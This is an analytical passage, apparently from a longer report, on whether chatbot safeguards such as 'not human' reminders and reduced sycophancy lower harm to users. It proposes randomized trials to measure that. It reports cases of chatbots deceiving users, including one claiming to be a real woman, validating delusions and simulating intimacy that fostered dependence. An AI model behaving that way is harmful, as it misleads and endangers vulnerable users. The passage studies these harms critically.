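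Cases like Thongbue Wongbandue's are the best argument for notices that a chatbot is not a person, since the chatbot's claim to be a real woman gave him a reason to travel. But he ignored his family's objections to the trip, so a notice might not have stopped him.

Reminding users that a chatbot isn't human tells them nothing new if they already know they are talking to software. Allan Brooks's belief in his discovery didn't depend on ChatGPT being human, and people in Kirk and colleagues' trial became attached to chatbots without mistaking them for people. The reminder also doesn't address whether the chatbot has feelings, which is the more common question among people who believe in a conscious AI.

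Engadget's *Google updates Gemini's mental health safeguards* reports that Google, responding to a lawsuit by the Gavalas family, said Gemini "clarified that it was AI" and referred the user to a crisis hotline many times. Google has an interest in making this claim, and its statement doesn't include what the chatbot wrote between the reminders. If the claim is accurate, repeated reminders did not prevent the harm over which the family sued. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI may have little effect among hundreds of sentences that suggest a relationship.

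The case can't show that reminders never work, because nobody knows how many users reconsidered after seeing one. A proper trial would randomly assign users of the same companion to receive reminders or not, and compare the two groups' attachment, hours of use and beliefs about the chatbot. It should also measure distress, since a reminder could hurt someone who has nobody but the companion to turn to.

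### Whether harm has fallen

No published study appears to have measured harm to users before and after any of these changes. The available figures describe chatbot replies or come from a single point in time. In an April 2026 American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, reported by Hindustan Times, 36% of the psychologists said that patients had become dependent on a chatbot, and 15% said that patients had developed distorted thinking or delusions. The survey shows that clinicians were still seeing such cases after OpenAI and others had reduced sycophancy, but there is no earlier survey to show whether the cases had become rarer.

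Comparing two dates would be difficult even with better data, for the same reasons that made the timing of the Vanderbilt cases hard to interpret. Companies also change several behaviours in one update.

Developers could avoid most of these problems, because they already give different versions of a model to randomly chosen users. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-5.1, but reported only how often the replies were undesirable. It could also have compared how often users in each group later showed signs of psychosis or mania. OpenAI estimates that 0.07% of users show such signs in a given week. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 235,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 0.05%. The two groups together would make up well under a thousandth of ChatGPT's weekly users.

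The true effect might be smaller, because many of those people would be ill whichever version they used, and the trial would have to be larger to detect it. Signs of illness in messages are also not a diagnosis, and a more sceptical chatbot might only lead users to hide their beliefs from it. Follow-up interviews could check for this. Such a trial could estimate each behaviour's separate contribution among real users if it included one version that validates less, another that simulates less intimacy and a third that makes fewer factual errors.
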